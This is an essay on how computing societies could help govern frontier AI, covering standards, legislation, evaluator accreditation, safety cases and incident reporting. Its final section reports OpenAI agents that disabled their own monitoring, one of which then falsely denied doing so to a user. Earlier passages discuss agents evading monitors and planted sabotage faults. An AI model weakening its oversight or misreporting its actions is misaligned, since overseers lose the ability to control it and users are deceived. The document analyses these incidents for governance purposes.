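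A team that follows IEEE 7000 can prove that it asked the questions and kept a record, but the standard does not specify the answers. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's American voice assistant replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. Either reply could have come from a process that met the standard. This flexibility lets the standard fit any product or culture, but it also lets an unambitious company write requirements that are easy to meet.

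The standard has no legal force. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) describes the use of IEEE standards as "wholly voluntary" in its front matter and states that following one does not amount to complying with any regulation. The document lists 77 people who voted on the text as individuals. ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adopted the standard under a fast-track procedure in November 2022.

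### Citation and adoption in AI law

Officials and advisers have cited the societies' work several times. A report on cybersecurity by the European Commission's chief scientific advisers cites the ACM's 2017 principles, according to ACM. An expert group set up by the Commission cited the IEEE's 7000 series as an example of useful standards in its 2019 ethics guidelines. A NATO website lists IEEE 7000 under IEEE (2021), and the European repository StandICT.eu lists the project under artificial intelligence. These references show that the work was noticed, which is the first of the four steps, but none of these documents required anyone to act.

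The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal obligations. It mentions neither the ACM nor the IEEE, though one of its recitals refers to the expert group's guidelines. Its rules for high-risk systems require good training data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight and testing, and they resemble the ACM's 2017 list. But Spiekermann and Winkler counted more than 80 institutions that had published lists of AI values, and most of the lists shared the same few values. The resemblance therefore doesn't show which list, if any, the legislators used.

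The IEEE also faces an institutional barrier in Europe. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement, which is a strong reason to use one. EU law lets only three European bodies write such standards, and the IEEE is not one of them. The Commission gave the work on the AI Act to two of the three, CEN and CENELEC, so the IEEE's text can become a harmonised standard only if they adopt it, perhaps by way of ISO. In 2023 the Commission's research centre compared several IEEE standards with the draft act and found that some could help to fill gaps. According to an analysis carried by the security site ThreatCluster, completion of the harmonised standards had slipped to late 2026, and the drafts still needed to deal explicitly with AI agents.

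The ACM repeatedly gave its views to American federal agencies. Its U.S. Technology Policy Committee urged NIST to consider the ACM's code of ethics and its 2017 principles when writing a framework for managing AI risks. The framework, published in January 2023, includes a passage on the professional responsibility of people who build AI, but NIST took its definition of professional responsibility from an ISO technical report, not from the ACM's code.

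State legislators made a similar choice. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, gave companies legal protection if they followed NIST's framework, the ISO 42001 management standard, or an equivalent. Texas's 2025 act refers to NIST's work. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to explain how they use national and international standards but does not prescribe one. A developer could cite an IEEE standard to comply, but nothing encourages it to choose one.

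ISO 42001 has also spread faster among companies than the IEEE's standards. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all obtained certificates under it. This is probably because corporate customers already ask suppliers for an ISO certificate on information security, and 42001 works the same way. IEEE 7000 requires more work from design teams and produces less that sales staff can show customers. Price does not explain the difference, since the IEEE made much of its AI ethics series free to read in 2023.

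### The ACM and Europe's code for AI models

The ACM's best claim to have influenced AI rules concerns the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers of large models comply with the AI Act. The Commission invited comments on successive drafts, and in January 2025 the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee reported in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) that the second draft had adopted eight of the committee's twelve recommendations on the first. After the Commission received the final code in July, the ACM announced in *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code included several of the recommendations, such as those on risk definitions and on working with government AI safety institutes.

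The committee's count is generous. One of the eight was to involve relevant technical and non-technical experts in evaluations, which the committee acknowledged the second draft mentioned only indirectly. Others were suggestions many people would have made, such as clarifying that the code covers more than text and images. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The ACM probably improved some wording, but its share can't be isolated among so many contributors.

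One of the committee's requests was distinctive enough to trace into the final code. The drafts listed the automated use of models for AI research and development as a systemic risk, because it could speed up progress beyond what safeguards can handle. The committee asked twice for its removal, arguing that faster AI research should not count as a harm to European science. The final code partly met this request. It names four specific risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and no longer lists automated research separately, but its definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other AI models without human direction.

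The committee was also wrong to want this. The drafters worried that developers might lose track of what their systems were doing once those systems did the research. They did not object to AI as a research tool, so the committee's reply about the benefits to scientists does not address their concern. The committee was right, however, to say of the same passage that the code should specify when planning ability becomes dangerous, since shops and factories routinely use machine learning for long-range forecasting.

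CEPIS, the federation of European computing societies, welcomed the finished code and encouraged companies in its network to sign it in *European Commission Receives Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### The split over extreme risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of technology, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the ACM's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the third winner, publicly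 rejected such fears, so any ACM position on extinction would have contradicted at least one of the three.

The BCS disagreed. It had argued against the pause that spring, partly because less scrupulous developers would ignore it. In July it published an open letter, with more than 1,300 signatures, calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. The letter called for the government to make Britain a leader in professional and technical standards for AI work, with a code of conduct and properly funded regulators. The society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that the country's technology community did not believe in a nightmare of robot overlords.

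The BCS letter cannot show what the rest of the profession believed, because its signatories chose to sign. Nor does it really contradict the warning about extinction. Someone may think that AI will probably do a great deal of good and also that a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe should be a priority for governments. To refute the warning, the BCS would have had to argue that the chance was negligible, but its letter was about benefits and standards. A better argument for the letter was that ministers preoccupied with distant disasters might neglect ordinary software failures, like those that had already led to the conviction of innocent sub-postmasters. The letter also suited the BCS, which awards the professional qualifications it wanted AI workers to hold. In 2024 the society proposed that people in high-stakes AI jobs should be registered professionals.

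AAAI, the scientific society for AI researchers, has looked at the risks of advanced AI longest. A panel convened by its president met at Asilomar, California, in 2009 and was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, though it wanted more research on keeping systems safe. In April 2023, two weeks after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, 19 of the society's current and former leaders published a letter that described AI's benefits and risks and called for wider cooperation, but not for a pause.

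A later AAAI panel, on the future of AI research, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report. About three-quarters thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. If a private company did develop such a system, 82 per cent thought it should be publicly owned, but 70 per cent opposed halting research until people could fully control it. The respondents were volunteers and mostly academics, and their answer about scaling may be out of date because models have improved so much since then. The survey is still better evidence of what AI researchers think than any open letter, because the panel asked people on all sides the same questions.

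Individuals have continued to take public positions on issues where professional societies have not. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Fortune (2025) reported that the signatories feared economic displacement and threats to national security and civil liberties. The scientists who signed did so in their own names and without needing anyone's approval, as the cryptographers had in 1997.

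### What the societies have said about frontier AI

The IEEE responded cautiously to the excitement about AI in 2023. In a June communiqué, the IEEE Standards Association (2023) called itself a neutral technical organisation and made the uncontroversial point that it was necessary to harness AI's benefits while protecting against harmful uses.

The ACM's U.S. policy committee has published a great deal on AI but little on extreme risk. The ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee (2024) lists eleven policy documents for the year from July 2023, during which governments held their first AI safety summit and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Seven concern AI and cover national priorities, drug development, the detection of AI-generated content, election advertising, copyright, federal agencies' own use of AI, and the principles that the G7 countries were drafting for developers of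 advanced systems. Judging by its title, only the paper on the G7 principles was about the most capable models. The committee also held a webinar on autonomous weapons.

The European committee focused more on AI. ACM lists 21 documents from it between January 2023 and June 2025, one written jointly with its American counterpart, and about half concern AI rules. They include the two responses on the code for general-purpose models, comments on the G7 principles, and submissions on scientific advisory panels for the EU and the United Nations. Most were responses to consultations, so officials largely chose the questions.

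In October 2025 the committee's *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) warned that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can evolve unpredictably and operate beyond meaningful human control. The committee asked the EU to amend the AI Act and to supervise agents while they run, because a check before release cannot cover a system that keeps adapting (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025).

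Nine months earlier, the same committee had asked the EU to stop treating automated AI research as a systemic risk. The new brief discusses how self-optimising technologies could escape human control, which is close to the danger the code's drafters had in mind. The ACM has not reconciled the two positions.

In 2026 the ACM turned to practical guidance, with a brief in March on whether organisations should buy or build language models and another in June on AI agents. It also held an AI summit in Atlanta at the end of August, which covered frontier systems, governance and agents, according to UC Santa Barbara. Holding a conference does not commit the ACM to a position, and neither does the work of its interest group on computers and society.

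IEEE-USA has taken the clearest positions on legislation. In a letter on 23 June 2026, IEEE-USA (2026) asked the House science committee to pass two bills. The CREATE AI Act would give researchers and students access to computing power and data that only large companies can now afford, and the Workforce for AI Trust Act is meant to train people to build, evaluate and govern trustworthy systems. The letter's main argument was competition with China. Training evaluators could matter for safety because independent testing needs skilled people, but as the letter describes them, neither bill would restrict what a developer may build or release.

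Washington was debating this in the same month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to one of its models. IEEE-USA's letter mentions neither step. Its published priorities for 2025 listed ten aims for AI, data and privacy, including a skilled workforce, American leadership, protection against bias and helping people to tell what is planned from "what is hype". The list did not include loss of control.

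## Roles the societies could take in governing frontier AI

While the societies were answering consultations, other organisations were setting up ways to check frontier models. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on these frameworks. Government institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release by agreement with the companies. Independent evaluators do much of the rest. METR, a non-profit, measures how much AI systems can do unaided, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people. Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access like that of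 its own staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. Both companies kept some power to redact what the evaluators publish.

At the end of September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The commitment's four points include independent audits and stronger internal controls, but it is a form of self-regulation. Officials from the administration's AI task force later met the companies and set a deadline for appointing auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the date as 31 December,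 with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main federal bill in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and gives them heavier duties as they grow. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have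 to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, explain its test methods and list its staff's technical qualifications. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not edit the report first. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and the company had ignored its advice.

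In October Politico published a rival draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It also requires outside evaluators, but Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgment. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the threshold for blocking a model is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act but thought Anthropic's draft had better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand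 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as responding that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law.

Another House bill, from July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a federal AI centre by statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

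### Qualifying the evaluators

The White House deadline requires companies to hire auditors before anyone has settled who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argued that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Both writers have an interest in strict rules, which tend to favour established firms, and Desai runs one that sells accredited AI assurance. But their worry is sound. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects self-certified auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

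Suppose five evaluators have chances of 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of spotting a serious fault. A developer that can hire any of them and wants to avoid trouble will choose the weakest, so the chance of catching the fault is 20 per cent. If a qualifying test excludes everyone below 60 per cent, the same developer will choose the 60 per cent evaluator. Assigning one of the original five at random, without a test, would give a 58 per cent chance.

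OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have CAISI certify the assessors, and the FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary at the Commerce Department license them. Either could rely on a professional society for part of the work. The federal government already does this for clinical laboratories. It requires them to meet quality standards and accepts accreditation by the College of American Pathologists, a society of doctors, as proof that they do. The college also sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows and checks their results. A computing society could similarly give evaluators a model with planted faults, such as a hidden instruction to sabotage certain code, and publish how many each evaluator found. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society have some experience with accreditation because they set up a board in the 1980s to accredit computer science degrees.

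In September 2025 the British government planned to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who work in AI assurance, with professional certification as a longer-term aim. A body like the BCS could run that certification, though it would compete with ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors that already offers a credential in AI auditing.

The main obstacle is that nobody has a full list of what a frontier model can do, whereas pathologists know what is in the sample. A test with planted faults measures whether evaluators find the faults that someone thought to plant. The FRONTIER Act would also require evaluators to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which no examination in computing qualifies anyone to do. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

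Accountancy shows the risk of letting a profession check itself. The American accountants' society oversaw a system in which large audit firms reviewed one another, and Arthur Andersen received a favourable review from a competitor weeks after its client Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress gave a new independent board the job of inspecting public companies' auditors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticised the FRONTIER Act from an accounting perspective, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A society should therefore test evaluators on the government's behalf and leave the licence to an official who can revoke it.

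### Standards for tests, safety cases and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would create demand for standards that barely exist yet. It would require developers to use "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" to reducing risk, and auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches". OpenAI's blueprint also calls for common standards, so that one audit can satisfy several governments. Whoever writes the accepted methods will decide much of what the Act's phrases mean in practice, and the IEEE already writes standards.

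A useful standard for model tests would require developers to report together the number of trials, the expected amount of use, and the evidence that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to make an agent evade its monitor and never succeed. If the true rate of evasion were one in 1,000, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if the company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a day, a rate just below one in 1,000 still allows almost 100 evasions daily. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests.

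Safety cases need rules about structure. The writer of a safety case starts with one claim, for example that an agent cannot switch off its monitor without a person finding out within an hour. The writer then breaks it into smaller claims (the agent has no permission to edit the monitor, a separate system notices when reports stop, someone is always on call) and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see which failure would invalidate the argument. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The IEEE, with ISO and the IEC, already publishes a general standard for structuring such arguments, and adapting it to AI would take less time than writing a new one.

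A well-structured safety case can still be badly reasoned. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed shortly before, had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A developer's staff could make the same mistake about a model that has caused no trouble so far. A standard could counter this by requiring someone outside the company to argue that the model is unsafe.

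The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition covers stolen model weights, loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A standard could add what the definition lacks, such as a common severity scale, a fixed list of facts to report and a category for near misses.

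Timing is the greatest difficulty, because the six companies plan to set their own control standards in January 2027, and IEEE 7000 took about five years to complete. Methods also go out of date so quickly that the bill would let the government revoke an evaluator's licence for using obsolete ones. The voting machine dispute also showed that manufacturers' employees can come close to controlling an open working group. A society would do better to publish short guides, revise them every few months and turn them into formal standards only when the methods have settled.

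### Registering practitioners and protecting those who refuse

Applied to frontier AI, the BCS's 2024 proposal for registered professionals would mean a public register of the people who approve a model's release or supervise powerful agents inside a company. They would have to refuse approval when they thought the evidence was inadequate and report serious danger, and they would lose their registration if they knowingly signed something false. The scheme would avoid many of the objections to licensing all software engineers, because it would apply to perhaps a few hundred jobs at companies that can afford it.

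The FRONTIER Act already requires named people to sign some documents. A lead partner must sign each verification report and certify that the report omits nothing material, that the organisation was qualified and that the organisation has no conflict of interest. Annual audits need a signature too. A society could therefore start the register with these signatories and add developers' own staff later.

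A duty is unfair to employees unless the law protects them when they carry it out. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees from retaliation for reporting severe risks to managers or regulators, but it does not mention employees who refuse to do the work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, had a heading for whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an engineer, report an incident confidentially, but it would require the government to review only developers' reports.

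In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let them raise concerns anonymously with their boards, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A professional society could be that organisation. It could receive reports, have specialists assess them and pass on the serious ones without naming the employee. It would need lawyers, secure systems and insurance. The IEEE's history is discouraging, since it supported whistleblowers for about twenty years and then stopped. The main deterrent is the risk of being sued, which a legislature could remove by protecting the society when it acts in good faith.

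Registration would probably do little by itself. In the 2018 experiment, showing developers a code had no detectable effect on their decisions, and American engineers ignored a voluntary software licence. A register would matter only if a law or a major customer required a registered person's signature.

### Publishing dangerous findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, where they have always existed, rather than in any one product. They do not affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings.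 They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

The researchers' employers went to the government themselves, unlike in the 1981 dispute over prepublication review. The 1981 scheme had an appeal committee, but cryptographers outside the two companies have no way to question the decision to withhold these findings, and they cannot examine the work.

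Keeping the methods secret is reasonable for a time, because publishing them now would help attackers before banks, hospitals and governments could change their software, and updating one program can't fix a mathematical weakness. But secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. As independent rediscovery becomes more likely, withholding the methods protects less and a precise warning becomes more valuable.

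Computing societies could agree on rules before the next discovery. The IEEE's security symposium already expects authors who find a flaw to explain how they told those affected, but a conference's rules have no effect on a company that does not want to publish. A broader scheme could work as follows:

1. A society chooses a small panel of cryptographers from several countries, who declare their interests and agree to confidentiality.
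2. A company with a dangerous finding lets the panel check it, under whatever security the governments concerned require.
3. The panel announces whether the finding is real and which kinds of system need replacing first, without giving the method.
4. It sets a date for reconsidering publication, so that secrecy ends unless someone can justify extending it.

The scheme would give organisations that must spend money on new software an independent reason to believe the warning, and give academic cryptographers a say in when the method becomes public. Its weakness is that the companies and the US government would have to show outsiders some of their most sensitive results. They have no obligation to do so, and might refuse foreign members altogether. Every extra person who knows the method also increases the chance of a leak. The International Association for Cryptologic Research would be better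 suited than the ACM to host the panel, because its members have the right skills and come from many countries.

### Advising legislators

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI the source of independent technical advice to policymakers. A federal agency would have more access to classified information and unreleased models than any society could, but it answers to a Cabinet secretary, and its advice may change with the administration. In 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had scrutinised missile defence. The societies could do part of that office's work. Some of their best work has been explaining technical points privately to congressional staff, as USACM did with DNS security.

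The FRONTIER Act shows what such advice could achieve. The bill would let the under secretary raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Training methods improve every year, so developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Its developer would then fall outside the bill unless it had also trained a larger model, and the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that the rules would not spread to them. A technical adviser could explain the drawback of this reassurance and suggest tests of ability as an additional trigger.

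A society could keep a list of specialists who agree to answer factual questions from legislators' staff within two days. The specialists would publicly disclose their employers and funding, and would take no position on the legislation they are asked about.

The societies have difficulty getting legislative staff to call them. Companies bring finished texts, as Anthropic did with its draft bill, and trade associations can respond within days. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the FRONTIER Act when its sponsors introduced it and promised to keep engaging with them, but did not comment on any particular clause. A professional society cannot match that access with occasional letters. It would need a few permanent staff in each capital whose main job was to know which aide was drafting which clause.

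### Objections to giving the societies these roles

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. Including them on a society's panels would invite suspicion, but excluding them would lead to worse decisions. The ACM's Turing Award raises a similar concern, because Google, which signed the September commitment, has paid for its $1 million prize since 2014. A society could take evidence from company employees but give the vote only to members with no financial interest in a developer, much as USACM separated its expert panel from its own position on the Clipper chip. It would also have to refuse developers' money for any programme that judged them. These rules would deal with the obvious conflicts of interest, but not with those of academics who hope to work at a laboratory later.

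The second difficulty is speed. The companies had about three months between signing the commitment and the deadline for hiring auditors, and the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its licensing rules. The ACM's ordinary approval process is poorly suited to such deadlines. But the delay comes mainly from agreeing on the society's position, and most of these roles do not require that. Formal standards would still be slow, but once a society's council has approved a panel and its remit, the panel can mark an evaluator's test or answer an aide's question without asking the council again.

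The lack of access to unreleased models is a harder problem. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see how agents behave in daily use, while a society would be writing guidance on systems it had never examined. It could use public models to test evaluators, but its standards would depend on what people with access were willing and free to tell it. Lending members to government institutes would help. OpenAI's blueprint proposes temporary government posts for experienced AI researchers, and IEEE-USA's fellowships could serve as a template.

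Members also disagree about whether advanced AI could cause an extreme disaster. A vote on the probability of extinction would deeply divide a society, but most of these roles don't require one. Members who disagree about the danger can still agree that 3,000 tests do not establish a one-in-a-million failure rate. Their disagreement matters when deciding how much risk is acceptable, and legislators should make that decision themselves.

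Finally, stronger organisations are already doing some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, shares safety practices among developers, and its members have the models, the money and the staff. But they are companies, so the Forum's standards need outside scrutiny just as a company's own framework does. Open letters from staff carry first-hand knowledge, and after what Hashim described as a summer of rogue AI incidents and employees' warnings of disaster, they probably did more than any society's statement to draw attention to the problem. Societies would be most useful in routine work that cannot be done through letters and needs to continue after public attention moves on, such as inspecting auditors and keeping registers.

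### Testing the roles on OpenAI's monitoring failures

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI reported from October 2026. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent, assigned to migrate a program, had removed the program's link to the monitoring system so that the new version would match a reference copy, then falsely told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguard and decided that routine instructions allowed them to weaken it.

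OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It did not class the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

A standard would have had the best chance of preventing both incidents, and it would have required no new science. In 1972 a study for the US Air Force by the consultant James Anderson set out the requirements for a mechanism that restricts what a computer's other programs can do. It must be tamper-proof, always operate and be small enough to test thoroughly. A mechanism fails the first requirement if an agent can turn off its own alerts or delete its monitoring link. A company following a standard based on Anderson's requirements would have put the controls where the agent had no permission to change them. The standard would not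 have explained why the agents acted as they did, or stopped the second one from giving a false answer.

Accredited evaluators might have found the weakness earlier if they had checked what permissions the agents had. Accreditation could not have guaranteed this check, and a report every six months would not have caught two failures within a few days. Evaluators would have made more difference afterwards, because the public has only OpenAI's account, and they could have examined the records and judged whether "benign" was a fair description.

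Registration would have changed little. Nobody asked an engineer to do anything a conscientious person would refuse, and the user whom the second agent misled had no reason to report a problem. But a registered person responsible for permissions might have asked why the agents could edit the monitoring, and would at least have been answerable for the decision to allow it.

Rules on dangerous publications would not have prevented the incidents either. OpenAI published its account within about three weeks, and knowing that an agent misread an instruction is of little use to an attacker. Such rules could have specified which technical details the company could safely release so that other developers could check their own systems for the same fault.

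Advice to legislators might have changed what the law requires after incidents like these, though not what the agents did. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's subversion of monitoring as a critical safety incident only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The first agent apparently deceived nobody. The second gave its false answer after removing the monitor, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that neither case came near the bill's threshold for catastrophe. Unless the government treated the incidents as a loss of control, a term the bill's list of definitions does not explain, OpenAI would probably not have had to report either one. OpenAI's blueprint would limit mandatory reports to critical incidents involving deployed models, and these happened during internal work. An adviser could have proposed a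 simpler rule requiring developers to report any case in which a model disables its own monitoring outside a test, whatever its apparent motive. The sponsors could add that rule when they reintroduce the bill in 2027.
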